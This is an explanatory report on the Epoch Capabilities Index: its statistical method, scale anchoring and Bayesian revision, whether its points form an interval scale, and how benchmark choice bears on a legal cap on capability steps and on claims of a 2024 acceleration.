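Nearly saturated tests have little influence on this sum. With a slope of 1, a model 3 units above a test's difficulty should score 95%, and a model 4 units above it should score 98%. Placing a model one unit too high therefore adds only 3 points of error on that test, compared with 23 points if the model's ability is close to the test's difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor* quantifies this with a toy version of the ECI. A score of 50% on the private problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier would place a model at 161.6, give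 or take 0.75, while a score of 95% would place it at 176, give or take 4.

Least squares alone can also produce absurd values. If a model's only score were 100%, the best fit would be infinite ability, since the curve never quite reaches 100%. The method therefore adds a penalty for large values. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the program minimizes

Σ(predicted score − observed score)² + 0.1/(M + 2B − 2) × [Σ(α_b² + D_b²) + ΣC_m²]

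where M is the number of models and B the number of benchmarks. With the founding paper's 179 models and 38 benchmarks, the multiplier in front of the brackets is 0.1/253, or about 0.0004. This is small enough to make little difference to a model with plenty of informative scores. For a model with a single score of 100%, on a test with difficulty 0 and slope 1, the estimate would stop at about 3.3 units, where the expected score is 96%. Beyond that point the penalty grows faster than the error shrinks.

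The 3.3 in this example comes mostly from the chosen size of the penalty. Ho and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

### Zero, the unit and the public scale

The scores determine how models and benchmarks stand relative to each other but do not fix a zero or a unit. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, because the equation uses only the difference between ability and difficulty. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. Someone therefore has to choose the zero and the unit, as with a temperature scale.

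Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test from 2019, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, the original GPT-4 scored 1.60 and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81. With high reasoning effort, o3 scored 2.51 and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

The public index uses two models as its anchors. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and all other values follow from

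ECI = 130 + 20 × (C_m − C_Sonnet)/(C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

If the anchors were at 1.81 and 2.65, as in the founding paper's list, 0.84 raw units would equal 20 points, so one raw unit would equal about 24. o3 would have an ECI of about 147. Ho and colleagues estimated from releases since 2023 that the leading models gain an average of 0.55 raw units a year, which would be about 13 points. These conversions are approximate because Epoch AI, in a comment under its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, specifies GPT-5 with medium reasoning effort as the upper anchor.

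Only differences between ECI scores carry meaning, and the scale has no maximum. A point is one-twentieth of the estimated gap between two anchor models from 2024 and 2025, so its size depends on how well Epoch AI has measured those two. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, which is 24 points above GPT-5. If new data widened the raw gap between the anchor models by 10% and changed nothing else, Fable's lead would shrink to about 22 points. A legal limit of 5 points would then allow a 10% larger raw gap between models, with no change to the law or the new models.

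### Adding benchmarks

The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, up from 38 in the founding paper. Epoch AI looks for tests that are varied, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. It runs some of them itself and takes other scores from public leaderboards and developers' reports. Each score must be between 0 and 1, which excludes tests that produce Elo ratings. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get an ECI.

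Old, saturated tests such as MMLU and WinoGrande stay in the index. They distinguish poorly between today's best models, but they link those models to much earlier ones through the models in between, as the easy test did in the example.

This design avoids one problem with simple averages, which fall when harder tests replace easier ones. The ECI assigns a very hard new test a high difficulty, so a score of 5% on it need not lower a model's estimated ability. If weaker models score 1%, the 5% may even raise the estimate.

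A model's ECI can still shift slightly when new data are added, even if nobody has tested that model again, because the program estimates everything together. An auditor should therefore take the new model's value and the reference model's value from the same fit, and the law would have to specify which fit counts. Epoch AI publishes its code, so an auditor with the same table of scores could repeat the calculation.

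Estimates of a new benchmark's difficulty are uncertain at first. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests because almost every model still scored near the bottom of the curve.

### How well the founding paper's index held up

Ho and colleagues first tested whether a single ability value per model could reproduce the scores, and found that it did so fairly well. The predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The prediction errors followed a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted at repairing software on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which requires work with images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Google's Gemini models tended to do better.

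A single number describes humans less well than AI models. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an extension by outside researchers, reports that most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the opposite. No single ordering of the tests by difficulty can fit both patterns, so the extension gives each test-taker four abilities. Estimating four abilities requires more data than is available. Only 6% of the cells in the extension's table contain a score, and extra assumptions were needed to get an answer from the fit.

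Ho and colleagues also compared the index with METR's time horizons, which are estimates of how long a task each model can complete. They fitted a relationship between ability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models that had one, and tested it on the other 40%. Ability accounted for 85% of the variation. Scores on GPQA Diamond alone accounted for 75%, and the median among the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. The comparison is useful evidence because METR's measure was not an input to the index.

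Using a different anchor benchmark hardly affected the results. The researchers also removed random groups of benchmarks 100 times and re-estimated the yearly progress of the leading models each time. The median was 0.54 units, close to the original 0.55, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. This supports using the index to measure average progress over several years, but a step cap depends on the gap between two particular models, which may be less stable.

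They also replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The two versions fitted the scores about equally well, accounting for 86% and 87% of the variation, but they imply different step sizes. Going from 85% to 95% is the same gain in ability as going from 50% to 60% if the line is used, and about three times as large a gain if the curve is used. The data did not show which version is right, so the choice between them is partly a matter of convention.

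To look for signs that developers tune their models to famous tests, the researchers compared the abilities estimated from benchmarks that major developers had reported with those estimated from benchmarks that none of them had. Estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, equal to two to three months of progress at the paper's average rate. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, so the result is compatible with either no tuning or a modest amount.

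### Detecting a sudden acceleration

A rule might apply to the pace of progress instead of the gap between two models. Anthropic's policy, for example, includes a test of whether progress has reached twice its expected rate. Ho and colleagues checked whether an index could detect such a speedup by simulating data in which they knew whether the pace had changed.

Researchers created artificial models whose ability rose at a steady rate until a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, and then at two, four or eight times that rate. They also created artificial benchmarks that grew steadily harder over the same period. Each model received noisy scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks. The researchers estimated the models' abilities from these scores alone, then fitted a line with one bend to the estimates for the leading models, with the date of the bend chosen by the program. They counted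 the result as an acceleration if the line was steep enough after the bend compared with before.

With moderate noise and every model speeding up, it detected a doubling within two to three months. With eight times as much noise, detection took about four times as long. It detected larger accelerations hardly any faster.

In simulations with no acceleration, the method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it as a prompt for further investigation, combined with other evidence. False alarms would often trigger an automatic waiting period based on this method. The simulations were also easier for the method than real data, since each artificial model had a single ability behind all its scores.

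On real data, the method placed a bend around April 2024, shortly before the first reasoning models appeared. The rate of progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95. The researchers had set their threshold at 2, so this did not count as an acceleration, though it would have with a threshold of 1.9.

### The Bayesian revision of November 2026

The original method finds one best value for each ability, difficulty and slope. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (4 November 2026), Álvarez and Barry announced a version that instead estimates a range of plausible values for each. It keeps the same equation and two anchors.

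The new program draws thousands of complete sets of abilities, difficulties and slopes. It draws sets that agree well with the scores more often than sets that agree badly. A model's published ECI is the average of its values across all the draws, and the published 90% interval leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of those values.

An auditor can compare two models directly by subtracting the reference model's ability from the new model's in each draw and checking whether the difference exceeds the cap. A standard run produces 4,000 draws. If the difference is larger than 5 points in 3,000 of them, the estimated probability that the step exceeds a 5-point cap is 75%. The law would still have to specify what probability is enough to count as a breach. Comparing two separately published intervals would be a poorer test, because errors in a benchmark's difficulty or slope can affect both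 models in the same direction and partly cancel when one ability is subtracted from the other.

The program now also estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark from the data. The noise is greatest at an expected score of 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. If a benchmark's typical error is 5 points in the middle, it is 3 points at 90% and 1.4 points at 98%. A 3-point miss is unremarkable at 50% but a serious mismatch at 98%. Under the old method, both misses added the same amount to the total.

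That change gives scores close to 100% more influence than they had before. It also requires a cut-off, because the formula for the noise, a beta distribution, cannot handle a score of exactly 0% or 100%. Epoch AI records these scores as 0.1% and 99.9%. Within two weeks of the announcement, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) reported that the choice of cut-off affects the index. The likely reason is that the beta distribution depends on the logarithm of the share of wrong answers. Recording a perfect score as 99.99% instead of 99.9% makes that share ten times smaller and raises the log-odds from 6.9 to 9.2, whereas least squares would hardly distinguish the two scores.

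The program now uses priors, which are broad starting assumptions about the values, instead of a penalty on large values. The priors treat every ability or difficulty between −50 and 50 on the raw scale as equally plausible. Slopes share a prior whose spread the program estimates from all the benchmarks, so the estimate for a benchmark with few scores stays closer to a typical slope. Like the old method, the priors use no information about a model's developer, release date or training compute, so a model doesn't get a higher ECI for being new or expensive to train.

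With so broad a prior, the estimated capability of a model that had aced every test could again become extreme. The new version guards against this by including a model only if at least four of its normalized scores lie between 10% and 90%. It then uses all of that model's scores, including those outside this range. The four-score minimum would matter for a law that applied to unreleased models, because a developer would have to run each checkpoint on enough tests of suitable difficulty before it could have an ECI, and the supply of such tests shrinks as benchmarks saturate.

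The published figures show no uncertainty for the two anchor models, because the program rescales every draw to put them at exactly 130 and 150. Uncertainty about the anchors' relative ability is instead included in the other models' intervals, which describe how far those models are from the anchors.

### Anthropic's internal version

Anthropic computes its own index, the AECI. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* describes it as the ECI's method applied to a larger dataset that includes results from Anthropic's internal benchmarks. Anthropic has published AECI values in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models, since Claude Mythos Preview. The values appear only as points on a chart, so the numbers in the post had to be read off the chart. Anthropic also uses the index to judge whether progress is accelerating.

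The additional benchmarks are useful to Anthropic because internal tests can be harder than public ones, and a model cannot have seen their answers on the internet. The company can also run them on a model long before its release, when no outside organization has scores for it.

But extra benchmarks make the values incomparable with the public ECI because they can change the relative distances between models. If only the anchors differed, a simple formula could convert one scale into the other, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. In the earlier example, Models B and C scored 27% and 50% on the hard test, a step of 1 unit. Suppose they also took an internal test with a slope of 1 and scored 27% and 73%. On that test alone, the step would be 2 units. A joint fit would give a step between 1 and 2, while an outsider with only the public scores would still calculate 1. For another pair of models,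 the internal test might reduce the step instead, so no single formula works for every pair.

The gap of about 5 AECI points that Brinton reported between Anthropic's internal and public models could therefore be more or less than 5 points on the public index. A regulator would need the unreleased models' scores on the public benchmarks to apply a cap written in ECI points. If the cap were written in AECI points, the regulator would have to run Anthropic's private tests on another company's models to apply it to that company.

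## Whether equal index steps are equal gains in capability

A cap written in index points assumes an interval scale, on which 5 points stand for the same gain in capability at 110, 150 or 174. Many familiar scales are only ordinal, meaning they rank things without fixing the distances between them. A four-star hotel is better than a three-star one, but the gap between them need not equal the gap between two stars and three. With an ordinal index, a regulator could tell which of two models is more capable, but the difference between their index values would have no fixed meaning.

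### The same ranking with different gaps

Suppose a developer's models A, B and C score 100, 110 and 119 on some index. Replacing every score x with e^(x/20) preserves their ranking, because e^(x/20) rises with x, but it changes the sizes of the steps between them.

| Scale | A | B | C | Step from A to B | Step from B to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 100 | 110 | 119 | 10 | 9 |
| exp(x/20) | 148.4 | 244.7 | 383.8 | 96.3 | 139.1 |

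If a law caps each model's gain over its predecessor, a limit of 9.5 points on the original index blocks B and permits C. A limit of 120 on the rescaled index does the opposite, even though the test results are identical.

On the ECI, a model's expected odds of success on a benchmark are proportional to exp(αx), where x is the model's score on the index and α is the benchmark's slope. Rescaling the index to exp(x/20) is therefore equivalent to measuring capability by odds instead of log-odds on a benchmark with a slope of 0.05.

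A small distortion of the scale can reverse which of two steps is larger when they measure 10 and 9. With curves of this kind, the step from B to C becomes the larger one once a point at 119 counts for about a quarter more than a point at 100. To reverse steps of 20 and 5 (from 100 to 120 to 125), a point at 125 must count for about 27 times as much as a point at 100. Doubts about the scale therefore matter most when steps are similar in size, as they would be under a cap set close to the normal pace of progress.

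### Where the spacing comes from

In August 2026 Gregory Lewis, then a contractor for the research organization Forethought, argued that none of the usual measures of AI capability is an interval scale. Lewis accepts that scores put models in roughly the right order. If one model scores 60% on a mathematics test and another 40%, the first is probably better at mathematics. But the scores alone do not show that it is 50% better, or that it is ahead of the second model by as much as the second is ahead of one that scores 20%.

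An index based on item response theory gets its distances from the curve that links ability to expected score. Take three models that score 50%, 75% and 90% on one benchmark, and read off their abilities from three different rising curves:

| Assumed curve | Gain from 50% to 75% | Gain from 75% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Logistic (S-shaped) | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 − e^(−x), steep at first and then flatter | 0.69 | 0.92 |

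Each curve fits the three scores exactly. The later gain is smaller than the earlier one on the straight line, equal to it on the logistic curve and larger on the third curve. With only one benchmark, choosing a curve just defines the ability scale, so no score could show that the choice is wrong.

Using many benchmarks turns part of this choice into an empirical claim. If every benchmark follows a logistic curve in the same underlying ability, then the models' log-odds on one benchmark, plotted against their log-odds on another, should fall on a straight line. Real scores are too noisy to test this clearly. Ho and colleagues tried replacing the logistic curve with a straight line, which fitted about equally well. The Akaike information criterion, a standard measure of fit, only slightly favoured the logistic curve.

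If benchmarks share a logistic curve, the ratio of two steps' log-odds gains should be the same on every benchmark, because the benchmark's slope cancels out. For GPT-4.1, o3 and GPT-5, the ratio differed widely between two benchmarks. On OTIS Mock AIME, the step from GPT-4.1 to o3 was 3.3 times the step from o3 to GPT-5 (2.15 against 0.66), but on FrontierMath the first step was less than half the second (0.55 against 1.20). Epoch AI's table from 2025 puts the three models at 136.3, 144.3 and 149.6, which makes the first step about 1.5 times the second, a compromise between the two benchmarks' conflicting results. Noise near the bottom of FrontierMath's range may account for some of the difference, and three models are too few to reject the shared curve.

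Lewis doubts that one curve shape suits every benchmark, whatever its mix of easy and hard tasks. If each benchmark can have its own rising curve, g_b, an analyst can replace every ability C with f(C), for any order-preserving function f, and each curve g_b(x) with g_b(f⁻¹(x)). Every predicted score stays the same, because f⁻¹ undoes f. The scores therefore determine only the order of the abilities, and exp(x/20) is one of infinitely many functions that preserve that order.

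Lewis grants that swapping one reasonable curve for another hardly affects the broad picture, and worries more that people design benchmarks to separate the models of the day, so the tests and the models change together. The ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so even a crude rescaling leaves a chart of several years' progress looking much the same. But a different curve can change the relative size of two neighbouring steps, and a regulator enforcing a cap has to judge steps one at a time.

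### Rasch models and Mokken scaling

A stricter model gives the distances a clearer meaning. In the Rasch model, every question has the same slope, so that

ln(p/(1 − p)) = θ − β

where p is the chance of a right answer, θ is the test-taker's ability and β is the question's difficulty. If one model is a unit abler than another, its log-odds are higher by 1 on every question, however hard, and its odds are about 2.7 times as high. A question that the weaker model gets right half the time is one that the stronger model gets right 73% of the time, and a chance of 10% becomes 23%. Rasch called this property specific objectivity. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, compare it to the way a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer should agree on the same temperature.

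The drawback of a Rasch model is that its questions must all have the same slope. Truong and Koyejo describe a long dispute over what to do when they don't. Rasch's followers discard questions with the wrong slope because they believe these don't measure the same thing as the rest. Other psychometricians keep them and estimate a slope for each, as Epoch AI does. A Rasch version of the ECI would have to drop WeirdML or ARC-AGI, because their slopes differ. Dropping tests for this reason could be a mistake in a safety law if it excluded the best available test of cyberattack skill.

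Even a perfect Rasch scale leaves open whether to measure gains in log-odds or in odds. Three models with odds of 1, 2 and 4 of answering a question correctly are equally spaced in log-odds, but the gaps between their odds are 1 and 2. The data fit both descriptions equally well. Lewis adds that the log-odds of answering benchmark questions are not the same thing as capability. A model could gain one unit on exam-style mathematics without becoming one unit better at finding new results, an ability that may not be measurable in units.

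Mokken scaling has a far weaker requirement, which is only that a test-taker with more ability never has a lower chance of answering a question correctly. The curve relating ability to the chance of a correct answer can have plateaus, sudden rises or any other shape that never falls, so the method suits a much wider range of tests. However, it produces only a ranking, so it can place model C above model B and model B above model A but cannot compare the two gaps.

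A ranking is enough for Anthropic's 14-day wait and the EU Code's comparison of scores. A 5-point cap requires distances between scores, which the ECI provides without meeting the Rasch model's strict conditions.

### The same problem in schools

Educational testers faced this problem decades before AI researchers did. *Test Scaling and Value Added* (2012) explains that the number of right answers on a test is not an interval scale when the questions differ in difficulty. Percentiles and grade equivalents (the school year in which a typical pupil would earn the same score) are not interval scales either.

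Vertical scaling, which places tests for different school years on one scale, is the task most similar to building the ECI. Testers link neighbouring years through shared questions or pupils, much as the ECI links old models to new ones. Depending on the method, children's measured yearly gains shrink or grow as they get older, and the test results give little help in choosing a method. Lewis points out that school testers may have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils, whereas the ECI is based on a few dozen benchmarks and roughly 200 models.

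In *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory*, Lord (1974) found that harder questions tended to have steeper slopes in six sets of test data. Stretching the ability scale where the slopes were steep removed the pattern. So the same data could mean either that hard questions separate people sharply or that people at the top are further apart than the original scale suggested. Lewis finds that the ECI's harder benchmarks also tend to have steeper slopes, and uses this to question whether AI progress accelerated in 2024.

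The psychologist Joel Michell objects more generally that when psychometricians fit their models, they assume without testing that mental abilities have a quantitative structure. Length has this structure, because laying two rods end to end adds their lengths. If AI capability lacks it, there is no fact about whether an index rise from 100 to 110 is the same gain in capability as a rise from 140 to 150, and more benchmark scores would not change that.

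How much this matters in practice is the subject of Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*. Earlier work had found a modest gap in reading scores between Black and white American children at the start of kindergarten, which grew rapidly over the next few years. The two economists asked whether that growth would survive a change of scale that kept every child's score in the same order. They searched for the scales that made the gap grow least and most. The figures below, from the 2012 working version by Bond and Lang, give the gap in standard deviations on two reading tests:

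| Test | Scale | Kindergarten | Third grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peabody test | Published | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Peabody test | Least growth | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Peabody test | Most growth | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| ECLS-K test | Published | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| ECLS-K test | Least growth | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| ECLS-K test | Most growth | 0.11 | 0.75 |

The ECLS-K test used item response theory, so in principle a score meant the same thing every year. On its two extreme scales, the gap either hardly changed or grew almost sevenfold. The extreme scales for the Peabody test are implausible because they are nearly flat with a few large jumps. But Bond and Lang also tried a more defensible scale, the one that best matched the children's results on an earlier vocabulary test. On that scale the gap shrank slightly, from 0.24 to 0.19.

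The size of a gap in one year is often more robust than its change from year to year. On the ECLS-K test, every scale that Bond and Lang tried put the third-grade gap between about 0.5 and 0.75. A capability step is a change score, and in 1966 the testing expert Thorndike, whom Bond and Lang quote, thought that unequal intervals became critical for "something as fragile as a change score", though they did little harm in rough studies of how two things were related.

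Bond and Lang discussed their work with measurement specialists, none of whom told them that test scores were interval scales. One specialist said that some colleagues found the result deeply disturbing, while others thought it could not be important. Both reactions are understandable, because schools have used these scores for decades, but mostly to rank pupils or apply a pass mark, and neither use requires equal distances between scores.

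### Epoch AI's claim for its points

According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the ECI scale is linear, and a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Epoch AI adds that other things people care about do not necessarily scale linearly with ECI points.

If the ECI's equation is right, linearity means that on a given benchmark, a 5-point gain adds the same amount to a model's expected log-odds whether the model starts at 100 or at 145. This would justify a cap meant to limit log-odds on benchmarks, but a law against dangerous jumps in capability has a different purpose, and Epoch AI's own caveat leaves open how such jumps relate to gains in log-odds.

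People's impressions of new models give less support to the idea that equal index steps are equal gains in capability. Ho and colleagues put an early GPT-3 model at 1.01 on their raw scale, GPT-4 at 1.62 and GPT-5 at 2.61, so the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 1.6 times the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But they note that many people found GPT-5 the less impressive advance. They suggest this is because several notable models came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which made the change feel gradual, and because the data on older models are sparse.

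A difference in scale would also explain this. Replacing each raw value C with −e^(−C), which keeps the models in the same order, gives steps of 0.17 and 0.12 and makes GPT-4 the bigger advance. Public impressions also reflect price, speed and expectations, so they are a poor basis for choosing between these scales.

### Agreement with outside measures

A better defence is the index's close relationship with METR's time horizons. For raw ability C, Ho and colleagues estimated it as:

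time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

On the public scale, Epoch AI found that a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon when the index was launched. This conversion lets legislators understand what a point means. A 5-point cap would allow each new model to handle tasks about twice as long as the reference model could, whether the reference model scored 120 or 145.

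However, the relationship does not show that doublings are the right unit for capability gains. Suppose that model A in the earlier example can complete one-hour tasks. At one doubling per 5 points, B could complete four-hour tasks and C tasks of about 14 hours. The step from A to B is slightly larger than the step from B to C in doublings (2 against 1.8), but less than a third as large in hours (3 against 10), so the choice of scale is a problem for measures of task length as it is for the ECI. METR, like the ECI, fits a logistic curve to its results, so the agreement between the two measures does not independently test the assumption that this curve is correct.

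The conversion may also have changed. Epoch AI's figure dates from when GPT-5 scored 150, and the best models have since passed 170. METR's estimates for the most capable models are uncertain, which makes the conversion hard to check at that level. Until someone checks it, a cap that relies on it would rest on extrapolation in the range where the law has to work.

Another way to set the spacing is to tie scores to later outcomes. In *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, Bond and Lang replaced each test score with the average amount of education that children with that score eventually completed. After they corrected for measurement error, the gap between Black and white children was large and roughly constant, whereas the uncorrected gap grew rapidly in the early years. The rescaled gap has a clear unit because it is measured in completed education.

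An AI equivalent might convert index points into how much a model speeds up AI research, or into how many real computer systems it can break into. This would improve a step cap more than any refinement of the curve would, because it would tie the unit to the danger. But the regulator has to decide before the outcomes for a new model are known, so it would have to apply a conversion based on older models and assume that it still held.

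### A unit fixed by law

Laws can use units that do not measure anything fundamental. Noise limits are set in decibels, which express ratios of sound intensity, and nobody has to prove that an extra 5 decibels adds the same annoyance at every level. A legislature could likewise define a capability step as 5 points on a named index. The unit would need to be public, repeatable and stable, but Michell's objection would no longer prevent the law from using it.

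The ECI is not yet stable in this sense. In a comment under the announcement of the index, Epoch AI described a "rough plan" to keep the two anchor models' values fixed as benchmarks change, but it now says it may revisit these calibration points.

If two versions of the ECI have the same anchors but different curves or benchmarks, a model that scores 174 on one, well beyond the upper anchor, could get a different score on the other. Similarly, a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer can give the same reading at two chosen temperatures but different readings at others, because the liquids expand differently. A law would therefore have to fix the curve, the benchmarks and the fitting program as well as the anchors, and set out a procedure for replacing saturated benchmarks and converting the limit.

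With such a procedure, a conventional unit would make the limit legally predictable, because developers could work out in advance whether a model was within it. But it would not keep the permitted increase in danger constant, and nobody could tell from the index alone if the limit was becoming looser.

To apply a cap once, a regulator only needs the index to rank models correctly. A cap of 5 points above a reference model at 150 bans any model above 155. Rescaling the scores and the limit together would leave the same models on each side, as long as the order is preserved. Equal intervals become necessary when the law reuses the 5-point cap for a reference model at 174, because 5 points must then represent the same gain in capability at both scores. A regulator could avoid this requirement by setting a new ceiling for each generation, after examining what models near that level can do. The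 index would then only have to show which candidates are above the ceiling, but the size of the permitted step would depend on the regulator's judgement instead of a number in the statute.

A legislature that wanted to keep an automatic numerical rule could at least require the result to hold under more than one curve. The regulator would measure the new step and a standard past step with both the logistic curve and the straight line, and apply the cap only if the new step was larger under both. A step four times the size of the standard one would probably pass this check. A 10-point step compared with a 9-point standard might well fail it, and the legislature would then have to decide whether to favor the developer or the public when the curves disagree.

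## How the choice of benchmarks changes the size of a step

The size of a step would depend on which benchmarks are used even if everyone agreed on the curve that links ability to expected scores. An index measures general capability only through its benchmarks, so "general" means whatever those benchmarks have in common.

### Which tests get into an index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* compares the index to an IQ test, which is meant to measure a broad ability behind many skills. But IQ test designers write their own questions, whereas Epoch AI mostly collects benchmarks that other people built for other reasons. Some scores come from developers, who may report only the flattering ones. Epoch AI's own tests and independent leaderboards reduce that bias because they include good and bad results alike, but the index can still include only tests that somebody has built.

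Cost strongly influences which benchmarks people build. A computer can check the final answer to a mathematics problem or run a program to see if it works, so such tests are cheap to repeat on hundreds of models. If experts have to read every answer, few organizations will pay to repeat the test for each new release. The ECI excludes Elo ratings, so it also leaves out WebDev Arena, where people vote for the better of two web pages built by different models.

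Test designers also look for tasks that current models find hard but not impossible. If developers are all working on programming, their models will differ in programming, and designers will write harder programming tests to tell the models apart. Designers will write fewer new tests for skills that no developer is working on. Lewis's worry that tests and models change together therefore applies even when nobody cheats.

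For example, suppose a step cap applies to two models, Y and Z, that come from different developers and improve on the same reference model. Every test has a slope of 1 and counts equally, so the step is the average gain in log-odds.

| Test | Model Y's gain | Model Z's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Reading | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Mathematics | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Coding | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| **Average of the four tests** | **0.70** | **0.70** |
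| Three new, harder coding tests | 1.6 on each | 0.1 on each |
| **Average of the seven tests** | **1.09** | **0.44** |

On the new tests, the reference model might score 10%, Y 35% and Z 11%. A cap of 0.9 permits both models before the new tests are added. Afterwards it blocks Y, while Z's step is less than half the cap, although nobody has retrained either model. Adding three reading tests instead would have made Z's step the larger one.

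The effect is harder to predict in the ECI, because a test has more influence if its slope is steep and the models score near the middle of its range. The program also estimates the slopes from the same data, so it could attribute Y's large gains on the new tests to steep slopes and give Y a lower ability estimate. A disagreement about AI progress in 2024 depends on how the program divides such gains between the tests and the models.

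### The acceleration of 2024

Like Ho and colleagues, Epoch AI found an acceleration in April 2024, after which the best ECI score rose about 90% faster than over the previous two years. It also found that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Epoch AI connects both changes with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, which has a model practise tasks and strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. The timing matches only roughly, since OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the ECI acceleration.

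The accompanying table of models allows a crude check. The record score rose from 109.0 (Google's GLaM, December 2021) to 127.3 (GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024) and then to 154.0 (Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025). That is about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 17 a year afterwards, close to Epoch AI's figure. But if the count starts with GPT-3.5 (118.6, March 2022), the earlier pace is about 4 points a year and the acceleration is fourfold. The early part of the trend depends on a few models with uncertain scores. GLaM's plausible range, for example, is 89 to 116.

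A more careful analysis came in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- a mathematics index, computed with item response theory from answers to individual questions in several competition and research-level tests
- a similar index for the machine learning tasks in WeirdML V2

Epoch AI fitted eight trends to each measure, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. It compared them by fitting each trend to the early data, predicting later results, then adding one more observation and repeating the process. It judged the trends mainly by their average error over the six months after the data used in each fit. This guards against choosing a complicated curve merely because it fits the past.

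Frequent releases can also make progress look faster than it is. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways, one of which fills in the days between record-setting models with a straight line. The main conclusions were the same all four ways.

Three of the measures had accelerated, and a pair of straight lines fit each of them best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the analysis could not determine an exact rate. For WeirdML V2, a single straight line with no acceleration fit best.

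### Lewis's alternative explanation

Lewis points out that many new benchmarks appeared at about the same time as reasoning models. Most tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models were especially good at. On average, benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. When Lewis removed the penalty that pulls slopes towards zero in the ECI's original method, the newer benchmarks' slopes were about twice as steep.

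In the equation behind the index, the yearly rise in log-odds on a test equals the test's slope multiplied by the yearly rise in ability. With slopes 1.5 times as steep and ability growing 1.9 times as fast, log-odds on the new tests rise 2.85 times as fast as they used to on the old ones. The same increase could come from slopes twice as steep and ability growing about 1.4 times as fast, or from slopes 2.85 times as steep and no acceleration in ability.

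Scores from models tested on both old and new benchmarks should show which split is right, but strong models score near the ceiling on many of the old benchmarks, and weak models score near the floor on many of the new ones. Lewis grants that the fitting method can still separate the two effects, but only if every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape.

Lewis thinks METR's time horizons may share the problem, so they may not be the independent confirmation they seem to be. About a quarter of METR's tasks, the shortest ones, are single actions in software work, and most of the others are longer jobs made up of many actions. A small gain per action becomes a large gain on the whole job. For example, raising the success rate per action from 90% to 95% raises success on a ten-action job from 35% to 60%. METR's scores began to rise faster at about the point when models had mastered the short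 tasks.

An odd result supports the suspicion that the two groups of tasks do not belong on one curve. If an analyst changes the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passes every short task it failed, its estimated time horizon falls by about 25%. Because the method fits a single slope to all the tasks, turning those failures into passes makes the whole curve steeper, and it drops to a 50% chance of success at a shorter task length.

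The mathematics index has a similar weakness. Only one of its main components dates from before 2024, and its slope is 30% to 40% lower than those of the later ones. WeirdML V2, the one measure that did not accelerate, is a single benchmark and so does not join older tests to newer ones.

That fits Lewis's account, but Epoch AI has another explanation. WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. The analysis could also have missed a real acceleration, because it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

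Correcting for the mix of tasks might make the acceleration in METR's data larger. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 AI systems' results on 228 METR tasks without assuming that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In this analysis, tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The leading models in METR's data passed a 30-minute horizon around the end of 2024. If Fithian is right, a doubling after that date took more improvement than the doublings just before it, yet the later doublings came faster.

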